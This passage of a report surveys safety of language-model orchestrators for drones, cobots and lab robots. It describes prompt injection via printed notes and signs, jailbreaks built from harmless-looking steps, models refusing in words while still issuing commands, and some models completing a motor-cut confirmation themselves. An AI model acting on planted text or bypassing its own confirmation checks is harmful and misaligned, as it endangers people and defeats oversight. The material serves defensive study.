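*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) limits the model to a list of approved actions and conditions. The model arranges these into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that sets what the robots do in each situation. The validator is a parser that rejects any plan with a faulty structure or an action that is not on the list.

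One study compared eleven small open-weight models on five tasks, then tested the best three on 50 more cases. Falcon3, a model with 10 billion parameters, produced no acceptable plans unless its instructions included an example to copy. After extra training on 2,063 synthetic examples, the parser accepted 72% of its plans without an example in the instructions and 98% with two.

A plan that the parser rejects before take-off does no harm, but one it accepts can still be wrong for the situation. One of the five tasks was to find a target and freeze on reaching it. A ground robot could stand there all day, but a drone would hover over the target until its battery ran low.

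All of this work used generic robots in simulation. Majeed and Majid scored the plans by their structure and their similarity to reference plans, and left scoring how well the plans work in the simulator to future research. They also haven't tested how well their safety classifier, a separate model that screens commands, rejects dangerous ones. With the models they chose, translating a command from another language added about 4 seconds for speech and 5.5 seconds for text.

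### Models that redirect drones in flight

*UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model working during the flight. An operator might tell the drones to follow a group of cars in a grid. The model turns this into a formation, checks at regular intervals whether the drones still match the request, and corrects the formation if they don't. Between checks, each drone's controller adjusts the drone's speed based on its neighbours' positions, without the model.

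The team tried this in three simulated police chases and three simulated searches for a missing person, using between 8 and 24 drones. In one chase, three cars drove together and then separated at a junction. The controllers divided the drones among the cars by distance, which left the groups uneven and the grids distorted. At later checks, the model evened out the groups and restored the grids. The six demonstrations show that the method can work, but they are too few to establish how often it fails.

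To deal with stale positions, UAVgent stores the instruction as "follow this car" and looks up the car's current position at each check, instead of sending the drones to its last known coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the drones can drift from their assigned formation between checks. The limit gets looser as the wind gets stronger. The proof assumes that each drone keeps the same neighbours from one check to the next. That assumption fails when the cars separate, although the simulated drones coped. The proof also assumes that the size of the model's errors is known. If the model confuses two cars, the drones will closely follow the wrong one.

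The control rule has no separate term for avoiding collisions, so the spacing between drones depends on the formation the model generates. If the operator doesn't specify a spacing, the model's instructions for reading the command set it to 2, with no unit, while those for generating the formation set it to 1 metre. If the first value were lost between the two steps, every gap in the fleet would be half as wide.

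*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a fleet might wait for a model. In simulation, Gemini 3.5 Pro turned requests such as "form a circle" into target points for 3, 10 or 30 drones. It took about 34 seconds on average with the smallest fleet and 50 with the largest, and occasionally more than 100. While the model worked, a separate filter corrected the drones' speeds 20 times a second. If the model's answer was late, malformed or outside the geofence, the drones held their position.

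No drones collided, even when the team sent ten of them to the same point or told each to swap places with the one opposite. But the simulator supplied exact positions. The filter starts to push two drones apart when they come within 0.8 metres of each other. If each drone's measured position is wrong by half a metre, two drones could collide before the filter responds.

Shibu and colleagues conclude that planning delays never compromise the swarm's physical safety, but their conclusion doesn't account for battery use. A drone that can fly for seven minutes would use about a quarter of its charge during a 100-second wait.

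### Four flights with real aircraft

In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan tested COLA, a system using GPT-4o, on three aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. A supervisor agent divided a search route among the aircraft, each of which had its own agent. The agents turned instructions such as "yellow come home" into function calls, and a conventional autopilot flew the aircraft. Human pilots handled the take-offs and handed over control in the air. An outside team observed all four flights.

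| Flight | Did the supervisor agent take control? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Two aircraft returned automatically, and one needed a manual override |
| 2 | No | The agent reported that safety conditions were not met |
| 3 | No | The same refusal, after a change to the code |
| 4 | Yes | All three aircraft completed the mission, including an unplanned change |

On the first flight, wind caused one aircraft to miss its last waypoint. Reaching that waypoint was supposed to trigger the return, so the aircraft never started back. A second trigger based on time or battery level would have started the return anyway.

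The two refusals may have come from a discrepancy in the reported altitude, but the team did not establish the cause. The fourth flight went ahead after the team refined the safety-related wording of the model's instructions. The new wording may have corrected a false alarm or loosened a check that had found a real problem. The operator kept repeating the command while the agent was refusing, which was safe because a pilot already had control of each aircraft. Without those pilots, three aircraft would have hovered and drained their batteries while the operator tried again.

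The team counts the first and fourth flights as successes, but only the fourth met all four of its conditions for success, one of which was that the aircraft return without a pilot's intervention. During the fourth flight, the operator unexpectedly asked for one aircraft to come back early and for another to take over its remaining points, and the agents did this correctly.

COLA had performed well in simulation, including when a battery ran down early. The simulations did not reveal the refusals, the noisy sensor readings or the undocumented differences in how manufacturers connect their aircraft to the same autopilot software. Ludwig and colleagues recommend repeated field trials and conventional safety logic alongside the model. Each of the three aircraft had its own safety pilot, so the flights provide no evidence that one person could safely supervise the whole fleet.

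## Can an attacker or a malicious user misuse the orchestrator?

Someone can also cause a wrong volume, speed or flight path on purpose. An outsider may use prompt injection, which means planting text that the orchestrator reads and treats as an instruction. The text may be on a label or sign, or in a document or device message. An outsider may also reach the equipment through a poorly protected network, and an authorised user may ask for something harmful.

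| | Liquid handler | Cobot cell | Drone fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Uses the wrong sample or abandons a run | Moves the wrong part or stops work | Lands in the wrong place or follows the wrong vehicle |
| Network access | Changes volumes or recorded results | Runs a different program, within any limits the safety system still enforces | Redirects or grounds many aircraft at once |
| Malicious user | Makes a dangerous material or ruins a colleague's samples | Damages products or equipment | Spies on people or flies at them |

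Planted text can only trigger actions the orchestrator already has a tool call for. An intruder on the network may be able to bypass the orchestrator and any validator built into it. A malicious authorised user has genuine credentials, so checking who sent a command won't stop them. Almost all the evidence comes from researchers' attacks on test systems.

### Planted text

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether printed notes could hijack models that planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above with a note in view, then asked each model which item to pick up and where to put it. With 20 notes, three table layouts, three versions of the operator's command and ten repeats, each model faced 1,800 attacks. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o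 (released in 2024), 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B (2025).

These averages hide large differences between notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed official authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. An attacker would choose the kind that works, so the higher figures matter more. The attack success rate on Gemini also rose from 21% to 41% when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule, because some notes could then replace the rule.

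In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation and followed it anyway, so the models had not misread the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate of successful attacks mostly to the model attending less to text, and they warn that this resistance may be brittle. No arm moved in the study, but a motion planner would probably not have stopped these attacks, because putting a banana in the wrong basket is a safe movement.

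Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs to attack models that interpret camera images from drones and other vehicles. The signs work without the attacker touching the vehicle or its network. In simulation, they succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against a drone choosing an emergency landing place, and up to 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. These are the best results after software had searched for effective signs, and some simple signs failed. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in other real-world tests, with models that chose movements such as stopping or turning. At night, the rates ranged from 55% to 97%.

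In a fleet, a drone that sees the sign and reports its planted message to a shared orchestrator could change the plan for every other drone. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) examines how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions through a team.

Newer models have not reliably been harder to mislead. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) compared 12 models on planted text for wearable devices. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, and Gemini 3 was among the most susceptible. None of the success rates above comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which could be more or less susceptible.

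Added defences did much more to stop attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their attacks with three such defences, and the table gives the share that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
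| Software that hides text before the model sees the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hiding the text stopped all 5,400 attacks, but a robot that has to read labels can't use this defence everywhere. A laboratory could instead use a barcode scanner to read the labels. Conventional software would look up each barcode in an inventory and pass the model only the sample's identity. Someone could still stick the wrong barcode on a tube, but they couldn't use it to give the model new instructions.

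### Weak network access

An intruder who can send commands to a machine can misuse it without fooling a language model. Samarakoon and colleagues note that the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot software, lets programs join without proving their identity. These programs can then impersonate other parts of the robot or insert false messages. Its successor, ROS 2, can authenticate programs, but the installer has to turn this on. The second version of MAVLink, the drone message format, supports signed messages, but the installer has to turn these on too.

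Many orchestrators also depend on a model in a distant data centre, so sensor readings travel to the model over a network and commands travel back. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this connection in which an intruder can falsify the sensor data sent to the model or replace the model's answer. If the model orders a stop and the intruder changes the order to "continue", the model's safety training will not help. Encryption and authentication at both ends can prevent this, provided the keys stay secret.

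The consequences of an intrusion depend on what the network can reach. On a liquid handler, an intruder who changes both a volume and the log could produce a wrong result that nobody questions. A cobot's speed and force limits should still hold if the intruder can't change its safety configuration. On a drone, the intruder might alter the fallback behavior or the geofence.

An orchestrator gives a laboratory a reason to connect instruments to a network when they used to stand alone. The network listings that help agents find devices under the Model Hardware Standard might also help an intruder find them. Access controls might stop the intruder from operating the devices, but Anthropic's announcement does not describe any.

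### Harmful requests and the limits of refusal

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but early tests on robots showed that attackers could easily get around this. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding prompts that defeat refusals, succeeded in 100% of attempts on three systems: a self-driving model, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The harmful tasks included blocking emergency exits and colliding with people. The models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

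A more lasting problem is that a robot command often looks harmless by itself. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space but potentially disastrous next to a person or a cliff. Similarly, "add 5 millilitres from bottle B" is harmless if bottle B holds water. The model may have only the bottle's label to go on and no information about who is nearby, so a user who wants to cause harm can misdescribe the bottle's contents or the robot's surroundings.

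A user can also divide a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) reports that attacks built from harmless-looking actions succeeded more than 80% of the time, on every model tested and with a defence in place. If the steps arrive in different sessions or through different accounts, no single conversation contains enough information for a refusal. Somebody has to check the combined effect of the steps, as with the shared waste bottle.

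Huang and colleagues describe models that refused a request in words but still issued the command, much as GPT-4o-mini did in the speed-limit test. A system should therefore check the tool calls and ignore the accompanying text.

Separate guardrails, which screen requests or plans, help. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several under five kinds of attack, with GPT-4o as the planner. All substantially reduced hazardous outcomes, but none was best on every measure, and the planner generally completed fewer safe tasks with guardrails that raised more false alarms. Huang and colleagues review another test, in which a guardrail using formal rules cut unsafe actions from over 90% to under 2.5%. Like the plan checks for cobots, such rules can miss a hazard that nobody has described.

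### RAND's test of biological design tools

In a laboratory, the most serious misuse would be an attempt to make a biological weapon. Specialised software can help design proteins and other biological material, but using it usually takes expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether agents could reduce the need for that expertise. RAND, a public policy research organisation, published the work on 25 June.

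The seven models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, all released between February and April 2026. In the first part, the agents had to name a suitable tool for each of 61 tasks. Each model gave 366 answers, three to each question in both multiple-choice and open form. Thirty-two questions asked only about a tool's function, and six of the seven models scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version of these. The other 29 described a specific and somewhat risky project, and many models' scores fell to roughly 30% to 70% on them, partly because of refusals.

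In the second part, most of the agents could operate the two design tools, but not every time. In the first case study, each agent made ten attempts under each set of conditions, and many failures came from a single mistake that a person might have corrected. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as reliable as the others on one of the tasks.

Refusals and content filters blocked many of the riskier requests. They largely prevented Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from attempting the first case study, while the open-weight models refused much less often. Lee and colleagues call refusal a brittle defence against this kind of misuse, because a model can respond only to the purpose the user reveals. Filters also affect honest users, since one of these tools can help with vaccine design.

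The whole test took place on computers. No agent controlled a liquid handler, and nobody made the designs or checked whether they would work. Lee and colleagues also had no comparison group of people working without agents, so the study can't show how much an agent would help someone. The results may understate the agents' abilities, because nobody corrected their mistakes during a run or tried to defeat the refusals. But the team had also installed the tools in advance, which may have made the agents look more capable than they are.

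The study is good evidence that agents can handle the first steps with design software. It provides no evidence about growing, purifying or testing biological material, where a plan can fail because of the kind of physical problems Claude had at Genentech. An orchestrator connected to both a design tool and a liquid handler would link design to physical work, so a laboratory has good reason to require separate permission for each. Anyone who needs synthetic DNA may also have to pass a supplier's screening.

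### Separate networks

In December 2025, nine cyber-security and law-enforcement agencies from the United States, Australia and five partner countries, including the US agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against giving an AI system persistent access to the equipment network and prefer to send data out to the AI. They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

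The guidance is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure, so it isn't aimed at many laboratories and drone companies. It also suits a model that analyses data better than an orchestrator, which needs some route to the machine to send commands. A laboratory could keep that route narrow by having the orchestrator leave proposed jobs on an outside server. A program on the equipment network would then collect each job, check it and run it. An intruder who took over the orchestrator could still submit bad jobs but couldn't connect to the liquid handler directly.

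The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary program. If an orchestrator uses a technician's account, investigators can't easily tell whether the technician or the orchestrator raised a robot arm's speed.

### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each person and program gets only the access their task requires. An orchestrator that dilutes samples doesn't need permission to change the calibration, and one that photographs roofs doesn't need permission to move a geofence. Restricting access this way leaves fewer actions for planted text to trigger or a malicious user to request.

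Ordinary tool formats don't provide this protection. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) cites a test of 675 tool calls from five language models, run by the developers of the Device Context Protocol, a format for connecting models to devices. The standard format check in the Model Context Protocol refused none of the 138 attempts to exceed the agent's permissions and only 1% of the calls resulting from prompt injection. A list of permitted functions and ranges for each device refused all 138 attempts and 78% of the injected calls, but such a list can still allow a wrong command that falls within its limits.

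### Authenticated commands, and device text as data

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this remaining problem by comparing each command with the job the user authorised. Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to room 101, and a sign along the way says that deliveries now go to room 103. The route to room 103 is free of obstacles, so a safety check would allow it. In the paper's design, the operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. Conventional software then rejects any action the model proposes outside that mission.

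The software also records where each piece of information came from. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but text from a camera or a retrieved document can't change the destination. The same rule would suit the plain-language descriptions in the Model Hardware Standard. A description could state that an arm weighs 20 kilograms, but it shouldn't be able to authorise a new task or raise a limit.

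In 240 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B followed planted instructions 109 times (45%), and the software rejected all 109 actions. This is encouraging, but the test involved no robot or simulator, and changes that fall outside a signed list are the easiest to catch. If the operator had signed a mission that allowed any room on the floor, the software would have accepted room 103 as a destination. An attacker can also keep a robot idle with repeated false warnings, which is more dangerous for a hovering drone than for a delivery robot.

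None of this stops an authorised user who signs a harmful mission. Narrow permissions, a second person's signature for dangerous work and logs that the user can't alter make misuse harder. The company that supplies the model can also watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic promised in August 2026 to develop a "physical safety roadmap" that would strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse, but the announcement gives no date or specific measures. Its enforcement would also cover only people who use its models, while the Model Hardware Standard works with models from any company.

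## Which technical barriers stop a bad command?

Several layers of software and hardware between the language model and the motors could stop a bad command. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer is enough, because the information needed to judge a command arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's instructions before anything happens, but it needs sensor readings to check whether the room is clear, and it can check whether an arm is braking in time only while the arm is moving.

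The table starts with the barrier nearest the model and ends with the one nearest the motors.

| Barrier | What it receives | What it can refuse | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted command list | The name of an action | Any action not on the list | A permitted action with the wrong amount, place or timing |
| Validator | The full command and a record of the equipment's state | Values out of range, steps out of order | Errors in the record, hazards with no written rule |
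| Simulation | A whole program and a model of the equipment | Overflows, collisions and other effects of several steps | Anything the model of the equipment leaves out |
| Real-time filter | Current sensor readings and the next movement | The unsafe part of a movement | A misplaced boundary, a misleading sensor, a pointless task |
| Device limits | A target value for one device | Values beyond that device's range | Other devices, people, the contents of a vessel |
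| Hardwired interlock | One physical signal, such as a door switch | Power or motion while the door is open | Everything except that signal |
| Emergency stop | A press of the button | All further powered motion | Danger that nobody has noticed |

These barriers can't always make up for one another's failures. Suppose a plan is safe only if the checks on instructions, surroundings and motion all work, and each works for 99% of plans. In the worst case, no two checks fail on the same plan, so only 97% of plans are safe. A perfect check on motion would raise that only to 98%, because it can't correct a misunderstood instruction.

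### Lists of permitted commands

The simplest barrier is to restrict the orchestrator to a small set of requests. In *PUDA* (2026), a software system for self-driving laboratories, an agent can combine named commands into a protocol, but only human-reviewed driver methods can operate the hardware. The software can confirm that a command exists and send it only to the intended device. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a similar arrangement for a chemical analyser, which accepts only approved measurement methods and takes requests in order from a queue.

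A list of allowed commands is easy to test, and nothing the model writes can get an unlisted command through. But if the list includes "dispense", the model can still dispense the wrong amount, and if it includes "run this script", the model may be able to do almost anything.

Developers can also reduce risk by splitting commands into separate tools. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* describes DroneServer, which gives language models 98 tools for flying drones. DroneServer has separate tools for positions measured from different reference points, because a wrong guess about the reference point could cause a crash. It also has separate tools for uploading and deleting a geofence, so that stricter rules can apply to deletion.

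### Checking the values

The validator in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks that a command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, if the robot arm is still holding a test tube, the validator rejects a command to pick up the pH meter and sends the agent the reason.

DroneServer treats the language model as an untrusted commander. Its validator checks the sender's permissions, the rate of commands, the height, speed and coordinates, and whether the destination is inside a geofence. If the validator itself fails, the server blocks the command. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

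The server keeps its own geofence because an autopilot's fence gives no warning when somebody has switched it off. In 110 simulated trials, no drone left the permitted zone. However, the request in these trials was to fly 50 kilometres north, which almost any fence would stop, even one drawn 20 metres too close to a crowd.

DroneServer also required confirmation before dangerous actions such as cutting the motors. The server described the consequences and supplied a code, and the client had to repeat the request with that code. This stopped accidental calls and forged codes. But when the developers gave models a malicious instruction, some persistent models completed the confirmation themselves and cut the motors of a simulated drone. Only the fixed limits on height, speed and position held every time. A confirmation step is a much stronger barrier if the confirmation has to come from somewhere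 the model can't reach, such as a separate device held by a person.

Validators also have faults. Confusion between ways of measuring height turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground five times in DroneServer's code. In one case, the autopilot had reset the zero point to wherever the drone last armed its motors. DroneServer handled all 29 of its developers' safety tests as intended, but the developers caution that they could test only the attacks they had thought of and that the tests ran in a simulator.

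### Running the program in simulation first

A simulation can catch effects that build up over several commands, such as an overflowing well. Delley and colleagues run a simulation before each block of commands, and it also rejects a transfer into a plate with its lid on or from a well that earlier steps have emptied.

In one case, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then planned to mix with seven tips, which spanned 63 millimetres, and to take samples in two groups of four. Checking each value separately would have missed the problem, because the position and the number of tips were both valid.

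This simulation tracks volumes, shapes and time, but it doesn't model how dense dye settles in a well, so it passed the dilution program that put the tips on the floor of the plate. A more detailed simulation would help with known problems, but somebody has to discover each one on the real machine first.

### The token system at Duke and Maryland

A list of commands is too restrictive when an agent has to invent new experiments. Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland wanted an agent to write its own control code for a trapped-ion experiment, which holds charged atoms in an electric field and controls them with lasers. Bad code could damage the apparatus. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a safety filter between the equipment and the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8.

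The filter forwards a tool call only if it has an authorisation token, a digital permit bound to the call's exact contents. If the agent changes even one number after approval, the token is no longer valid. A token from the automatic review works once.

The automatic review has four steps:

1. A code checker scans the script for forbidden operations.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script and lists every operation it would perform on the hardware.
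3. The filter compares each frequency, voltage, power setting and pulse with the limits the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within limits, the filter issues a token. If a value is too high or too low, it blocks the call. If the simulator can't reach a clear answer, the filter blocks the call and refers it to a person.

A person has to issue the token for operations that risk irreversible damage and for instruments the simulator doesn't cover. These tokens are less restrictive because the operator can allow several uses and the permission carries over between sessions, though the operator can revoke it at any time. For the most hazardous equipment, the team set the filter to reject any script that operates the oxygen valve and gave the agent no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

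The agent still wrote useful programs to cool the ions and calibrate the lasers. With repeated advice from the operators, it also cancelled magnetic noise from the power lines, so an ion kept its quantum state almost ten times as long.

The team tested the filter on the Maryland system, with live control hardware but no ions. They wrote or generated 1,932 test scripts and ran about 250 further tests on the filter's internal parts.

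| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 631 realistic calibration scripts | All approved, with no false rejections |
| Scripts whose intended action exceeded a set limit | All blocked, including when small steps added up to the excess |
| Attempts to reuse a token or transfer it to another call | All failed |
| Attempts to forge or erase the log | All failed |
| Scripts aimed at matters left to the operator's settings | Some approved |
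| Scripts aimed at known gaps in the filter | Some approved |

The filter wrongly rejected none of the 631 scripts, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.5% for similar scripts. The count leaves out legitimate experiments that the filter excludes by design, such as those that must choose their next operation based on a measurement just made. The simulated light detector always reads zero, so the simulator follows only one of the possible paths through such a script. With 20 yes-or-no measurements, there could be over a million paths. The code checker therefore rejects these scripts when it recognises them.

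*Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory QLab, reports that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That result excludes the adversarial scripts that got through, which the team put into separate categories, so it doesn't show that the filter approved nothing harmful.

Some of those approvals happen by design, because the operator is responsible for setting the limits and the filter only enforces them. It can't check whether they are right. If several lasers feed one beam, each can be within its own limit while the total is too high, unless the operator has also set a limit on the total. The filter also stores approved scripts to save time, so after tightening a limit, the operator has to cancel old approvals by hand.

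Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the filter handles a device that the operator hasn't listed. They write in their description of the design that the filter blocks a call to such a device and refers it to a person, but in their list of boundary cases they write that an undeclared channel passes. A laboratory that adopts the filter should test this case before relying on it.

Three gaps remain. The code checker detects common kinds of misuse but not every way of writing a forbidden operation. The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the real devices. A separate software route also bypasses the review; the team left it open for convenience and plans to close it. The team wants to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code and reject anything not on it. This should let fewer dangerous scripts through but reject more safe ones.

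The team designed the filter for an agent that makes unintentional errors. The filter's guarantee covers only the hardware, so a script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. The evidence for that narrow purpose is unusually good because the team attacked its own system and published the failures.

### Safe-SDL: treating an experiment as a transaction

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) combines several barriers in one design for self-driving laboratories. It starts from an approved operating region, the set of conditions in which the system may run. The laboratory's state, x, includes its temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Rules of the form c(x) ≤ 0 define the region. If a reactor must stay at or below 80 °C, for example, c(x) is its temperature in °C minus 80. The laboratory is inside the region when every rule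 holds.

Each physical operation then becomes a transaction, an idea from databases. When a bank moves money between accounts, either both balances change or neither does. Safe-SDL applies the idea in six steps:

1. **Create.** The model requests a change, and the system logs the request.
2. **Read.** The system reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A simulation runs the whole change, including the states in between.
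4. **Test.** Software compares the simulated states with the operating region.
5. **Do.** If the test succeeds, the equipment acts. It stops if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** Sensors check the result, and the system releases the equipment.

In the paper's example, a model issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command. The model then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts.

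A database can reverse a half-finished bank transfer, but if something goes wrong during the fifth step, nobody can take a catalyst back out of a reaction. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, an October follow-up to Safe-SDL, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose marking irreversible operations so that the system can require stricter approval or forbid automatic retries. They would also give each command an identifying key and distinguish "accepted" commands from "completed" ones. If a confirmation got lost, the software could then recognise a repeated command instead of dispensing the liquid twice.

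Safe-SDL demonstrates much less than it proposes. It presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give the date. Much of its other support comes from existing laboratory systems that contain similar parts, and from language models' poor scores on laboratory-safety tests. Those scores are a good reason to build barriers, but they aren't evidence that these particular barriers work. The paper leaves results from real deployments to future versions. In October, Zhang and colleagues had an initial control engine and software for connecting devices, but still described the safety gate as proposed and had not completed systematic hardware and safety tests.

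### Slowing a drone before it reaches the fence

All the checks so far can take place before a machine moves. Safe-SDL also calls for a filter that corrects commands during the movement, using a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that measures how far the system is from danger. The safe set contains every state in which

h(x) ≥ 0.

For a drone near a fence, h can be the distance to the fence in metres, positive inside, zero at the fence and negative outside.

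The filter limits how quickly h may fall as it gets smaller. One possible rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −0.5h,

which means that the drone may approach the fence no faster than 0.5h metres per second. Suppose the orchestrator commands 8 metres per second straight towards the fence.

| Distance from the fence | Fastest permitted approach | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
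| 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A drone that starts 10 metres from the fence and always flies at the limit will be 3.7 metres away after 2 seconds and 1.4 metres away after 4 seconds. In theory it keeps getting closer but never crosses the fence.

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If u_AI is the velocity the orchestrator asked for, the filter chooses the permitted velocity u that minimises

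‖u − u_AI‖².

At 10 metres from the fence, the filter reduces a commanded approach speed of 8 metres per second to 5, the closest permitted speed. If the command also includes 3 metres per second along the fence, the filter leaves that part unchanged, so the drone can continue its survey. The calculation does not depend on who sent the command or why, so a persuasive explanation from a language model has no effect on it.

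The number 0.5 has to suit the drone's braking ability. Following the rule requires braking at 0.5 times the current speed, which is 4 metres per second squared at 8 metres per second. With 2 instead of 0.5, the drone could keep that speed until it was 4 metres from the fence, but it would then have to brake at 16 metres per second squared. That is more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and many drones couldn't do it.

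Barrier functions have worked in real flight. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) used one on a racing drone flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour, and a 10-gram onboard microcontroller did the calculations. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a related filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it kept the jet within limits on altitude, acceleration and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

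Checking an F-16's distance from the fence isn't enough, because the jet can still be inside it but flying too fast to turn away. The filter keeps predicting what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. While that manoeuvre would keep the jet within its limits, the pilot's commands pass through. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the manoeuvre until it fully replaces the pilot's commands. The filter needs an accurate model of the aircraft's motion, a mathematical definition of the limits, and a manoeuvre that reliably leads to safety.

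Human pilots flew the jet and the racing drone, but the filters act on the commands themselves, so the results are also relevant to language models. They are less informative about fleets, where each drone must also avoid the others. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance with geofencing, but only in simulation, and left the physical limits of the aircraft's controls to later work.

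### Where the guarantee fails

The mathematics guarantees that h stays at or above zero, but this keeps the drone safe only if h describes the real danger. Suppose the software places the fence 6 metres too far out. A drone 2 metres from the correct boundary then has an h of 8, so it may approach at 4 metres per second instead of 1 and continue up to 6 metres past the boundary. Orlando's geofence was also in the wrong place, and a barrier function would have enforced it there.

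Bad sensing has a similar effect. If the position is wrong by 3 metres, a drone that is 2 metres from the fence may register as 5 metres away, and the filter will allow 2.5 metres per second. The operator can subtract the largest expected error and limit the speed to 0.5(h − 3), which leaves less usable airspace. That margin is too small if the actual error is 10 metres. Zhang and colleagues propose stopping when readings are invalid or out of date. They also say engineers have to measure delays on the real hardware and check whether the system could become unsafe between two readings.

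The fence example also assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. A drone might already be flying at 8 metres per second when it comes within 10 metres of the fence, perhaps because the filter has only just started. If a heavy load limits its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop, so it will cross the fence at almost 5 metres per second even though the filter immediately commands it to slow down.

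Chemistry often lacks a usable h. In the shared waste bottle, for example, a filter has no distance to danger to measure, so a table of incompatible chemicals suits that hazard better. For temperature, h can be the limit minus the current temperature, but the equipment also has to be able to stop h from falling. If a reaction releases 500 watts of heat and the cooling system can remove at most 300, the temperature keeps rising even with the heater off. The filter would have to slow the addition of chemicals much earlier, which requires a good model of the reaction, and there may not be one for a new reaction.

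Zhang and colleagues propose a formula that covers temperature, contact force and the distance between a vial and an obstacle. They rely on separate controls and human approval for chemical, pressure and biological hazards, which the formula does not cover.

Safe-SDL describes its layers as independent, so that a mistake would have to get through several of them to cause harm. But the layers may share data. If the simulation, the operating region and the barrier function all use the same wrong fence position or bottle label, that single error gets through all three.

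### The barriers nearest the motors

The limits in a device's own controller can hold even if the orchestrator's computer fails or an intruder takes it over, provided the orchestrator has no permission to change them. DroneServer therefore requires confirmation before a client writes a safety-related setting to the autopilot. The confirmation tests showed that it would be safer to give the model no access to these settings. Device limits also don't account for what the device is being used on, so a hot plate that can safely reach 300 °C will accept a command for 150 °C even when the flask on it contains methanol.

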